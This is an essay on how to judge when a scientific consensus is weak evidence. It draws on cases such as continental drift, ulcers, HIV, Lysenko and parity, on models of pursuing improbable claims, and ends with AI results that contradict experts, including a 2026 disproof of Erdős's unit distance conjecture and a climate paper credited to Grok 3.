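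Hindsight makes the problem worse. Anyone scoring Wegener in 1917 now knows that he was right, and may be generous without noticing. People also choose markers after looking at the cases. If someone tried 20 useless features on four cases, and each feature was present half the time, the chance that at least one would separate the successes from the failures perfectly is:

1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 72%

With eight cases the chance falls to about 8%, so the further cases help. A much better study would remove the names from several hundred old disputes, describe each as it stood after five years, and ask scientists from other fields to score them without knowing the outcome.

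Histories of failed dissent mostly record the famous cases, which probably makes markers such as repeatable results and outside support look weaker than they are. Polywater and cold fusion are famous partly because they had, or seemed to have, one of these markers. A marker that barely distinguishes Wegener's theory from cold fusion might distinguish it much better from the thousands of theories that nobody tried to test.

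## When a scientific consensus is weak evidence

Wegener argued that continents drift, and Duesberg argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. Nearly every American specialist in their subjects disagreed with them. The specialists were wrong about continental drift but right about HIV, where they had much better evidence. A dissenter's chance of being right depends partly on how the experts came to agree, and an outsider can sometimes find that out without being able to settle the dispute.

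### Why a hundred experts can count as one

Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, discusses an example from his fellow philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them agreeing is no better evidence than the guru's word. Scientists who all rely on the same study are in a similar position.

Suppose that a study supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One favourable study then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which turns even odds into a probability of 80%. If a hundred experts read the study and believe it, the probability is still 80%, because they would have believed it either way. But if five experts each run a separate study and all get the same answer, the ratio is:

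0.8⁵ ÷ 0.2⁵ = 4⁵ = 1,024, a probability of 99.9%

Most experts evaluate what they read before repeating it. If a careful reader would spot the flaw in half of the studies that wrongly support a claim, and would never reject a sound study, the chance of accepting a false claim falls from 20% to 10%, and the likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 8. A second reader who looks for the same flaws provides no additional evidence.

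Separate studies can also share a mistake. If there is a 5% chance that every laboratory is using a method that would support the claim even if it were false, their agreement is at most 20 times (1 ÷ 0.05) as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, however many laboratories there are. A claim that started at even odds can't rise above a probability of about 95% until someone tests it with a different method.

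Sensible Medicine's *Errors in Science* gives the example of the belief that gardening helps prevent obesity. A 2023 review listed improved body mass index among the benefits of school gardening, but some of the papers it cited had not measured body mass index and others had found no change. A 2025 review then cited the 2023 one, along with a paper from the earlier review that had found no link between gardening and weight. Anyone counting reviews would have found two in agreement, but the three scientists who wrote the article know of no study showing that gardening helps prevent obesity.

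The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, quoted on the blog Vridar (2025), thinks it matters whether experts tried to repeat the work behind a belief or accepted it on authority. He gives more weight to agreement among hundreds of people in different places and institutions than to agreement among the handful who study an obscure topic.

### Miller's conditions

Tucker argues that when a large and varied group agrees without coercion, the best explanation is usually that its members know something. Miller replies that unrelated influences can push people towards the same mistake, and uses ulcers as his example. Palmer's negative survey carried great authority, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies profited from medicines that patients had to keep taking. The drug companies' influence is doubtful, since they helped to pay for Marshall's trial, but the other two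 influences were real.

Miller therefore sets conditions on the evidence as well as on the people:

- The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. At a United Nations population conference in 1994, delegates reached agreement partly by leaving phrases such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation.
- Several kinds of evidence seem to support the belief, and the experts aren't ignoring or suppressing any that seems to contradict it.
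- The people who agree are socially diverse. They differ, for example, in background, politics and source of funding.

The more fully a consensus meets each condition, the more likely it is to rest on knowledge.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disputes the need for diversity. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports his view that diversity is useful only because it helps experts gather all the evidence and judge it in several ways. On this view, stricter methods could do the same, and too much diversity might make it harder to limit the influence of personal judgement. Miller responds by imagining a consensus that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of studies in which nobody can find a flaw. If it emerged that tobacco companies had paid for all the studies, most people would stop trusting the consensus, and they would be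 right to. Stegenga's view may suit an expert who can examine every study, but an outsider usually can't, and can much more easily find out who paid for them.

### Solomon's defence of dissent

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, thinks that scientists should seldom all agree. In her theory, as described in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* (Rolin and Wray, 2008), a theory's empirical successes are its successful predictions, explanations and control of nature. Consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the successes. When rival theories each have successes of their own, dissent is appropriate, and scientists should divide their effort in proportion to those successes. Ambition, deference and a taste for simple theories do no harm if they favour all the successful theories equally.

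By this standard, geologists around 1930 should have kept researching both theories, since continental drift explained the ancient ice and the theory of permanent continents fitted gravity measurements. Instead, according to Šešelja's *Scientific Disagreements* (2026), research on drift largely stopped for 30 years. That figure is a little too high, because British work on magnetism in rocks revived the idea in the 1950s, but the delay still set geology back.

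Oreskes objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008) that arguably no theory has ever met Solomon's standard for consensus, not even plate tectonics, which Solomon used as her model case. Wesloh's summary, also called *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, lists what plate tectonics left unexplained in the 1960s, including puzzles about the strength of the Earth's interior. Solomon replied that the goal is scientific success, not consensus. Wesloh also points out that in 1994 Solomon had asked only that the winning theory be more successful than its rivals. That looser standard is far more useful to an outsider, because if every consensus fails the stricter one, failing it is no reason to doubt any particular consensus.

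Oreskes also complains that Solomon ignores people who use dissent politically to discredit inconvenient evidence. Solomon answers that dissent is productive only when it leads to successes that other theories lack. Duesberg's claim that drugs caused AIDS led to no such successes.

### Vickers's threshold

Peter Vickers, who led the survey of scientists about COVID-19, proposes a rule that people can apply without knowing the evidence. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, he argues that a claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as fact without hedging, and they form a large, international and diverse community.

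Scientists in the past were also sure of things that turned out to be false, and a percentage doesn't show how many of the 95% examined the evidence and how many trusted someone else. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies to three critics of the book that they all seem to accept some scientific claims as established facts. That is a fair reply to anyone who doubts everything, but it doesn't show that 95% is the right threshold. In his own survey of scientists from across science, even agreement that a virus causes COVID-19 fell just short of 95%.

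The requirement that the scientific community be international matters more than the percentage who agree, because it would have ruled out the American consensus against continental drift, however many American scientists shared it.

### Four beliefs before the outcome was known

In 1932 the belief in fixed continents met Miller's conditions poorly. Continental drift had respectable supporters in Europe and South Africa. American geologists could reconcile the fossils with the gravity measurements only by adding isthmuses for which they had no other evidence. Nobody had tested the belief directly, because no instrument was precise enough to do so.

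The belief that the stomach was sterile would have been harder to doubt in 1975. Doctors in many countries held it, and the stomach's acidity seemed a good reason to. But the belief depended heavily on a single large survey, and pathologists kept reporting bacteria in the stomach. Someone who read pathology journals might have noticed the conflict, but would probably still have accepted that acid caused ulcers, because drugs that reduced acid healed them.

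By 1995 the case that HIV causes AIDS rested on traced blood transfusions, death rates among haemophiliacs, drug trials and measurements of the virus in patients. A mistake in one of these would not have produced the same mistake in the others. A few experts still disagreed, and Tucker would say this meant there was no consensus. Miller thinks unanimity is too strict a requirement. If each of 100 specialists has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time.

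Several kinds of evidence also support human-caused warming. Laboratory measurements show that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and thermometers on land and at sea show that the surface is warming. Climate models predicted that the upper atmosphere would cool as the surface warmed, and satellites and weather balloons have found that cooling, which a brighter sun would not cause. Oreskes asks whether the scientific consensus might still be wrong, as it was about continental drift. Miller reports that she answers by checking the theory for signs of good science, including successful predictions, survival of attempts to refute it, and agreement between different types of evidence. He objects that the consensus then adds nothing, since the evidence would be just as good if only a minority accepted the theory. He is right, but her argument is stronger against someone who distrusts the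 majority because it doesn't depend on the consensus.

An observer could therefore have seen fairly easily that the consensus on fixed continents was weaker evidence than the consensus on HIV or warming, and might have doubted the consensus that the stomach was sterile. But these judgments depend on the date. In early 1984, before most of the evidence on HIV existed, the same observer should have been much less sure that HIV causes AIDS, even though the claim was true.

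A false belief can also do well on all of Miller's conditions. Until 1956 physicists thought that the mirror image of any physical process could also occur in nature, a principle called parity. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* recounts how Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee looked for the evidence and found that nobody had tested parity for the weak nuclear force, which causes radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu's team then did the test and found that the weak force violates parity.

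### Lysenko and political pressure

Trofim Lysenko, a minor agricultural scientist, promised the Soviet Union larger harvests by methods that assumed plants could inherit characteristics their parents had acquired. The government wanted good news about food and disliked the idea that heredity limits what people can become. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, died in prison in 1943. Slate Star Codex recounts that in 1948 the authorities condemned genetics as "a bourgeois pseudoscience". Ambitious biologists took up Lysenko's theory, and he kept his influence until the mid-1960s.

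If 95% of Soviet biologists would have endorsed Lysenko whether he was right or wrong, their agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence either way. An observer at the time could have noticed this by looking abroad, where biologists could safely disagree with Lysenko and most did.

People who reject the consensus on warming sometimes say that governments and universities have similarly rewarded one side. Scientists do face pressure to conform, and a climate scientist who disagreed might find it harder to get a job. But researchers have reached the same conclusion under governments with very different interests, including some that depend on selling oil. Lysenko's theory had no support like this outside the countries where his allies held power.

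Milder pressures can also make agreement look stronger than it is. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses. According to the philosopher John Beatty, whose account Miller uses, they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. In 1997 an American panel concluded that the evidence did not support routine mammograms for women in their forties. Scientific American reports that members of Congress then voted 98 to 0 for the National Cancer Institute to endorse the screening, and that the institute gave in. Its endorsement was therefore poor evidence that the screening worked.

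### Whether psychology fails more often than physics

Of the three failed theories that Slate Star Codex counted, two, psychoanalysis and behaviourism, came from psychology or psychiatry, and none came from physics. Three cases are too few to compare the fields. The counting rules also made physics look better, because they excluded the mistaken consensus on parity on the grounds that no large group of outsiders was arguing against it.

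Psychoanalysis had a weakness that physics mostly lacks. Slate Star Codex argues that the more training people received in psychoanalytic institutions, the more inclined they were to dismiss doubters. People who thought psychoanalysis was nonsense were also less likely to become analysts, so agreement among analysts partly reflected who joined the profession, as it does among astrologers.

Scientific American suggests that complete reversals are most common in young, small fields that have only just built instruments able to test their first assumptions. Physics was in that position in 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the aether, the substance that supposedly carried light waves, and found no trace of it. The magazine calls the rejection of parity conservation arguably the last such reversal in particle physics. How long a field has been able to test its assumptions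 is probably a better guide to the chance of a reversal than its subject is, although human behaviour is also harder to measure than particles.

### What a non-specialist can ask

Solomon argues in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* that laypeople can and should examine how experts reached their agreement. A good first step is to ask whether anyone has tested the belief directly, by looking with good enough instruments for an observation that would prove it wrong. The study of British haemophiliacs directly tested whether HIV or clotting factor was killing them. But before 1956, nobody had tested whether radioactive decay conserves parity.

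The number of independent methods matters more than the number of papers or signatures. Two methods are independent if a mistake in one would not cause the same mistake in the other, so ten surveys that use the same unsuitable stain count as one. The reference lists of two or three review articles will often show whether the articles all depend on the same few studies.

A consensus is also weaker evidence when little else depends on the belief being true. Drugs designed to block HIV's enzymes keep patients alive, and screening donated blood for the virus protected people who received transfusions. Both successes would be hard to explain if HIV did not cause AIDS, so each is a further test of that belief. Little outside the study of digestion depended on the belief that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so doctors were unlikely to discover the mistake in the course of other work.

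But scientists can rely on a belief in much of their work without testing it. American geologists studying ancient climates relied on the assumption that continents don't move. Unlike a useless drug, a mistaken map of an ancient climate could go unnoticed for decades.

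## Testing an improbable claim without believing it

Physicists could test whether radioactive decay violates parity without believing that it does. Scientists often work on ideas they think are probably wrong, and sometimes they should.

### Acceptance and pursuit

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, or treating it as true, from pursuing it because it seems to deserve more work. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Achinstein's list of what pursuit involves: stating the idea precisely, relating it to other ideas, applying it to new areas, working out its consequences and testing them. Achinstein deliberately left out believing the idea, or even thinking it probable.

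A low base rate is reason enough not to accept a claim that has nothing in its favour. If only 1% of such claims are right, this one is almost certainly wrong, and nobody should prescribe a drug or rewrite a textbook because of it. Whether to test it also depends on how much it would be worth if true and how much the test would cost.

Scientists can also reasonably look into an idea for reasons too weak to justify believing it. For example, an analogy with a problem they have already solved can be a sensible reason to investigate an idea, even though it is poor evidence that the idea is true.

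### When a test is worth its cost

The American philosopher Charles Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while checking each one takes time, energy and money. He thought scientists should choose among them partly on economic grounds, and later philosophers have developed the idea, including Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*. For a test that always gives the right answer, the simplest rule is to run it if:

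probability that the claim is right × benefit if it is right > cost of the test

Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being right, would be worth $1 billion if it were, and would cost $2 million to test. Then:

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

The expected benefit of the test is five times its cost, so it is worth running even though it will probably show that the claim is false. It would remain worth running until the probability that the claim is true fell to 0.2%.

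The benefit of a test includes only what would not have happened without it. If another laboratory would make the same discovery a year later, the benefit is having the discovery a year earlier. Many benefits also have no obvious monetary value, and Duerr and Fischer doubt that scientists can usually calculate whether an idea is worth testing. They want experts to weigh how likely the idea is to explain more, fit the evidence and agree with other knowledge.

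A negative result can also be valuable. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the particle or ruled it out. But scientists usually learn little from ruling out an improbable theory, because they already thought it was probably false.

### False positives and the queue

Suppose a test passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Of 1,000 claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, about 10 will be true. About 9 of those will pass, but so will about 50 of the 990 false ones. A claim that passes therefore has only about a 15% chance of being true.

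If a company or a health service acts on every pass, it will waste money on the false ones. The expected gain from testing one claim becomes:

0.01 × 0.9 × $1 billion − $2 million − 0.99 × 0.05 × loss from acting on a false claim

The gain disappears when that loss reaches about $141 million. If the loss is $200 million, each test loses $2.9 million on average, even though testing is justified under the simple rule.

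The remedy is to repeat the test before acting. Only about 6% of claims pass the first test, so repeating it for those adds $117,000 to the average cost. If the errors in the two tests are independent, a claim that passes both has about a 77% chance of being true, and the expected gain is $5.5 million even with the $200 million loss. But repeating the test doesn't help if the second laboratory makes the same mistake as the first, as chemists learned from polywater.

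A funding agency with many claims to consider has to compare them, because it can't afford to test every one that passes the simple rule. Testing 5,000 such claims at $2 million each would cost $10 billion. The original claim offers an expected $5 for each dollar spent. A routine improvement to an existing drug that costs $1 million to test and has a 30% chance of being worth $50 million offers $15. The improbable claim is still worth testing, but the agency should test the drug first.

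Cheap checks can reduce the number of claims that need a full test. Suppose a $20,000 check rejects 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Checking all 5,000 would cost $100 million and leave 540, of which 45 are true. Fully testing those 540 would bring the total to about $1.2 billion, and the agency would have lost only 5 of the 50 true claims. One such check was to ask how many neutrons cold fusion should produce, which took a physicist only a few minutes.

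The 1% may also be too high. In the earlier example, the 20 incompatible theories had an average chance of at most 0.18%. At that chance, a $1 billion benefit has an expected value of $1.8 million, slightly less than the test costs.

### Whether continental drift was worth pursuing

Few scientists before the 1960s thought continental drift deserved their attention even as a working hypothesis, according to Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*. The philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argue that geologists in the 1920s were entitled not to accept drift but were irrational to dismiss it as unworthy of pursuit. In their view a theory is clearly worth pursuing if it meets three conditions:

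- It explains important facts that its rivals explain badly or not at all.
- Its core ideas are at least as unified as its rivals', and it fits established theories in other fields at least as well.
- It offers some way of working on its main problems.

Continental drift easily met the first condition because of the ancient ice and the matching rocks. It also explained why certain snails lived on both sides of an ocean, even though they were unlikely to have crossed a land bridge.

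Šešelja and Weber think continental drift fitted physics better than its critics acknowledged. By 1924 most geologists agreed that a layer beneath the crust could flow. Scandinavia had risen after its ice sheet melted, which suggested that rock was flowing back underneath it. Wegener estimated that the ocean crust was no more than 5 kilometres thick and the continents about 100, so a moving continent would mostly push through the softer layer. Jeffreys objected that earthquake waves showed the Earth to be rigid, but Wegener answered, as Holmes did, that rigid rock can still creep. This evidence didn't prove that continents moved, but researchers could use it to decide what to investigate next.

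Du Toit then found that some rock layers in South Africa were more like those across the Atlantic than like others in Africa. Holmes proposed his currents, and gravity measurements at sea in the 1930s supported the version of isostasy compatible with drift.

The best argument against pursuing drift is that geologists could do little to settle the question. They could compare more rocks, but opponents already had an explanation for the resemblances. Nobody could measure a movement of a few centimetres a year or map the magnetism of the sea floor. Holmes admitted that his treatment of the currents was almost entirely qualitative. The historian Rachel Laudan concluded that the theory of drift made no progress or even regressed between 1930 and 1955, although Šešelja and Weber think she is too harsh about the 1930s.

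Šešelja and Weber's third condition is also rather lenient. They credit Wegener for his two forces because other scientists could test whether the forces were strong enough. The forces were too weak, and by this reasoning almost any testable mistake would count in a theory's favour.

Still, Šešelja and Weber seem right about small-scale research such as du Toit's journey, which produced evidence that geologists on both sides had to discuss. A large and expensive programme would have been much harder to justify before the instruments improved. Even Longwell, a critic of Wegener, thought that testing drift as a working hypothesis might be "productive of valuable results".

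### Zollman's model

Even when a field should keep working on an unlikely idea, scientists who all see the same results may all abandon it at the same time. Kevin Zollman studied this danger with a computer model in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) and found that a group can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with a group of doctors. An old drug works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation then runs as follows:

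1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors who are more than 50% confident give the new drug to 1,000 patients. The others use the old drug, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
3. All the doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their confidence by Bayes' rule.
4. They repeat the process until everyone has gone back to the old drug or everyone is nearly certain that the new one is better.

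Each batch of patients changes a doctor's odds that the new drug is better in this way:

odds after = odds before × (0.501 ÷ 0.499)^(successes − failures)

Suppose the new drug cures 480 of 1,000 patients. That result multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by about 0.85, so a doctor who was 52% confident in it is now 48% confident and switches back to the old drug. The new drug really is better, but about one batch in ten will look at least this bad by chance.

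When all the doctors share their results, everyone who was between 50% and 54% confident gives up the new drug after that one batch. If no one is left using it, no new data on it arrive and the mistake is permanent. When the doctors form a ring and each shares results with only two neighbours, the bad batch misleads at most three of them. The rest can keep using the new drug, and their results may eventually persuade the others to return to it. Doctors in a ring take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the better drug.

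Zollman later found that stubborn doctors protect a group in much the same way, because they keep testing a drug after a bad result. But a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree. He concluded that diversity of opinion is useful only for a time. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* similarly argues that ways of keeping scientists diverse can do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory.

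### How far the result holds

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings and found that the ring helps noticeably only on hard problems, those with few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal treatments. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per batch, the ring's advantage falls below two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and vanishes at 52.5%.

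Larger groups also benefit less from limited communication. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better drug, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group only 20, a long delay for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the fully connected group do better than the ring in this version of the model, so Zollman's effect does occur within it. They doubt that it often matters in science, because nobody knows which settings resemble a real field. They also point out that withholding data is an odd remedy when data are scarce. A field could instead encourage some researchers to keep testing both theories, or require more evidence before anyone treats a theory as refuted. Either would guard against an unlucky result without hiding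 it from anyone.

### Whether the ulcer case fits the model

Zollman's main historical example was Palmer's 1954 survey, which missed the bacteria in the stomach. He argued that the survey was too influential, and that the bacterial theory of ulcers might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read the survey or found it convincing.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann tested this account by searching English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 used words containing "acid", but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed bacteria in any detail. Researchers had therefore largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published.

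Doctors had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Early in the twentieth century Edward Rosenow had blamed ulcers on bacteria that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but others could not reproduce his results. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

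The search covered only one database and one language, and Radomski and colleagues could not find reliable figures on how often other scientists cited Palmer. His survey may still have discouraged someone from reviving the theory. But it cannot have ended a debate that had already died down, so it probably mattered less than many philosophers, including Miller, have supposed.

Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read mistake also reaches more people who might notice it. Freedberg and Barron had emphasized the right stain in 1940, in a paper that Palmer cited. Radomski and colleagues think that without the ulcer case, it would be hard to find a good historical example of a field that went wrong because its members communicated too much. The model still shows how that could happen, but it is weak grounds for advising scientists to share less.

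### When dissent does harm

Testing a claim usually risks far less harm than acting on it. Darby's study of British haemophiliacs tested Duesberg's theory without putting any patient at risk, whereas hundreds of thousands of people died in South Africa after the government let doubts about HIV shape its treatment policy.

Dissent can also do harm before any government acts on it. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some attacks on climate science hold back research. Scientists have to spend time answering endless objections, and some avoid certain subjects or understate their conclusions for fear of attack. Biddle and Leuschner proposed that dissent is harmful to science if it meets all of these conditions:

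- Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- The dissenters would rather expose the public to danger than risk imposing needless costs on producers, such as the makers of a product.
- The producers and the people in danger are mostly not the same.

The tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer fits this description well. Oreskes gives it as an example of dissent used as a political tool.

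Two other philosophers, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, object that such criteria can't reliably pick out harmful dissent. Scientists disagree about which standards apply and how to weigh the risks, so a field could use the criteria to silence critics it ought to hear. American geologists, for instance, thought Wegener's method broke the rules of good science.

The criteria also miss the deadliest case, the dissent of Mbeki's government. The third condition applies only to dissent that favours producers over the public, and the government said it was protecting the public from a dangerous drug.

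They may even catch a dissenter who was right, such as Lykoudis. He kept poor records and gave thousands of patients a mixture of antibiotics that he produced and nobody had properly tested. If he had been wrong, his patients would have suffered.

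## AI systems that contradict scientific experts

A contrarian claim is one that contradicts a consensus, whether a person or an AI system makes it. In March 2025, a paper that listed a chatbot as its lead author wrongly denied that people are warming the planet. In May 2026, an AI model correctly contradicted a belief that mathematicians had held for almost eighty years.

### Contrarian results and merely new ones

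Most results from AI systems do not contradict anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had made a discovery about enzymes. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. This dispute is about who made the discovery first, so it does not show how often AI systems are right when they contradict experts.

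A difficult result need not contradict expert opinion either. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls hearing about the May 2026 result on a video call and thinking the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, and was relieved, because he could more easily imagine a computer getting lucky with a counterexample than finding a proof. A proof would have impressed him more, but it would have confirmed what he already believed.

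### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Devlin, in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, gives the example of nine points, which make 8 such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three square. A large square grid of *n* points makes about 2*n* pairs.

Erdős found that a finer grid does better. Take the points with whole-number coordinates, and count those at a distance of √65 from one of them. There are 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². At a distance of √1105 there are 32, because 1105 is the sum of two squares in four ways. If you shrink the grid until that distance equals 1, every point well inside it has 32 neighbours one unit away. Multiplying 1105 by another suitable prime number doubles the neighbours again, but each doubling needs a much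 bigger grid. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than *n*:

pairs = *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

*C* is a constant, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1 + ε) once *n* is large enough.

Most specialists agreed with him. Noga Alon, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Nobody had found a substantially better arrangement, and mathematicians had shown that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance. But the best proven limit, about *n*^(4/3), dated from 1984 and was much too weak to rule out a counterexample. Erdős offered $300 in 1982, and later $500, for a proof or a disproof.

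### What the model found

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. The model was a general-purpose one, which the company had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. In outline, the proof works like this:

1. Start with a number field, a system of numbers that extends the ordinary fractions. Erdős's grid comes from a simple one, which includes the square root of −1.
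2. Move to larger and larger fields, whose numbers correspond to points in a space of more and more dimensions. Known theorems guarantee an endless series of fields in which these points don't become too sparse.
3. In each field, find numbers whose distance from zero is exactly 1. An ordinary prime such as 101 can break into more and more factors as the fields grow, and combining the factors in different ways gives a rapidly growing supply of these numbers.
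4. Collect the points in a limited region of the many-dimensional space. Many pairs differ by one of the numbers from step 3, and they remain exactly one unit apart when the points are flattened onto a plane.

Suppose that a field of size *f* gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f* pairs, where *B* is larger than *A*. Then:

pairs ≥ *n*^(log *B* ÷ log *A*)

*A* and *B* stay the same as the fields grow, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, which disproves the conjecture. In the version that Alon and colleagues published, this amount is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, soon raised it to about 0.014. Even then, the number of points must grow by a factor of about 10⁷¹ for the number of pairs per point to grow tenfold, so the counterexample is too large for anyone to draw.

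### Why mathematicians had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, says that for a human to make the discovery, a good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, believe that other number fields might help, and know enough about an advanced branch of number theory. Few people even tried seriously to disprove the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

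Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it. "Look for a counterexample" is nominally a one-bit hint, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but it gives more information to someone who thinks a counterexample is unlikely. If an expert gives a conjecture a 5% chance of being false, learning that it is false provides log₂(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

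Mathematicians who did look for a counterexample had reasons to give up. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one field and use more and more of its points. Every field gives Erdős's result again, so there is no obvious reason to try a series of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He thought of using larger ones but found them "very scary" to work with. According to Arul Shankar, the model spent most of its reasoning on attempts to build a counterexample and went through a wide range of ideas before it reached the one that worked.

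The belief was also easier to overturn than most scientific consensuses. Mathematicians knew that nobody had proved the conjecture, so the model contradicted an expert guess rather than an established result. Few people had seriously tried to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them for that purpose a month earlier, but nobody had any particular reason to. The search was a poor use of an expert's time because it was unlikely to succeed. It was a much better use of computer time, since the model could try many such problems and OpenAI needed only a few successes.

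### Who checked the proof, and what the prompt said

According to Computational Complexity's blog post *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, also of OpenAI, verified the proof. OpenAI then privately asked outside mathematicians to check it. Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory but had little experience with the problem, quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct. He and eight others then wrote their own shorter version.

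Two groups also translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one translation of 14,831 lines and an independent one of roughly 33,000. Both assume the same two older theorems without proving them. The group that wrote the shorter translation compared these theorems by hand with the original publications. A mistake in either theorem would affect both translations, but number theorists have relied on the two theorems for decades.

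Specialists accepted the result almost at once. Within a week of the announcement, Senger described the conjecture as disproved in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), which presented his unfinished work on the question that remained. Bloom, Sawin and others soon used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

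Outsiders know less about how the model found the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not its original output. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the proof was AI-assisted, not AI-generated. Computational Complexity agreed with the nine mathematicians, who treat the proof as the model's own, but suggested that the difference is a matter of degree.

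OpenAI's announcement did not include the prompt, so it is unclear whether the model was asked to prove or disprove the conjecture and picked the unpopular side itself, or whether a person picked that side by asking for a counterexample. OpenAI did release the prompt for a different proof. Scientific American reports that it included instructions to use up to 64 agents (copies working in parallel), to spend at least eight hours, and not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved. Instructions like these can make a model work on a question that experts consider hopeless, without specifying which answer to reach.

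None of this uncertainty affects the mathematics. Anyone with the right training can check the proof without trusting OpenAI or the model.

### The climate paper credited to Grok 3

In March 2025, the journal *Science of Climate Change* published a paper whose first author was Grok 3, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A Norwegian group that disputes human-caused warming founded the journal. The other authors were Jonathan Cohler, David Legates, Franklin Soon and Willie Soon. Legates and Willie Soon had opposed the consensus for many years. According to the paper, Grok wrote the whole manuscript and the four men guided it.

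One of its main arguments was that human emissions make up only about 4% of the carbon dioxide that enters the air each year, and that nature soon removes them. Climate scientists had answered this argument long before, with simple bookkeeping:

yearly rise in the air = human emissions + natural emissions − natural absorption

People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the amount in the air rises by roughly 20 billion tonnes. Nature must therefore absorb about 20 billion tonnes more than it emits, so it can't be causing the rise. The paper also gave the sun a large role in the warming, which doesn't fit the cooling of the upper atmosphere.

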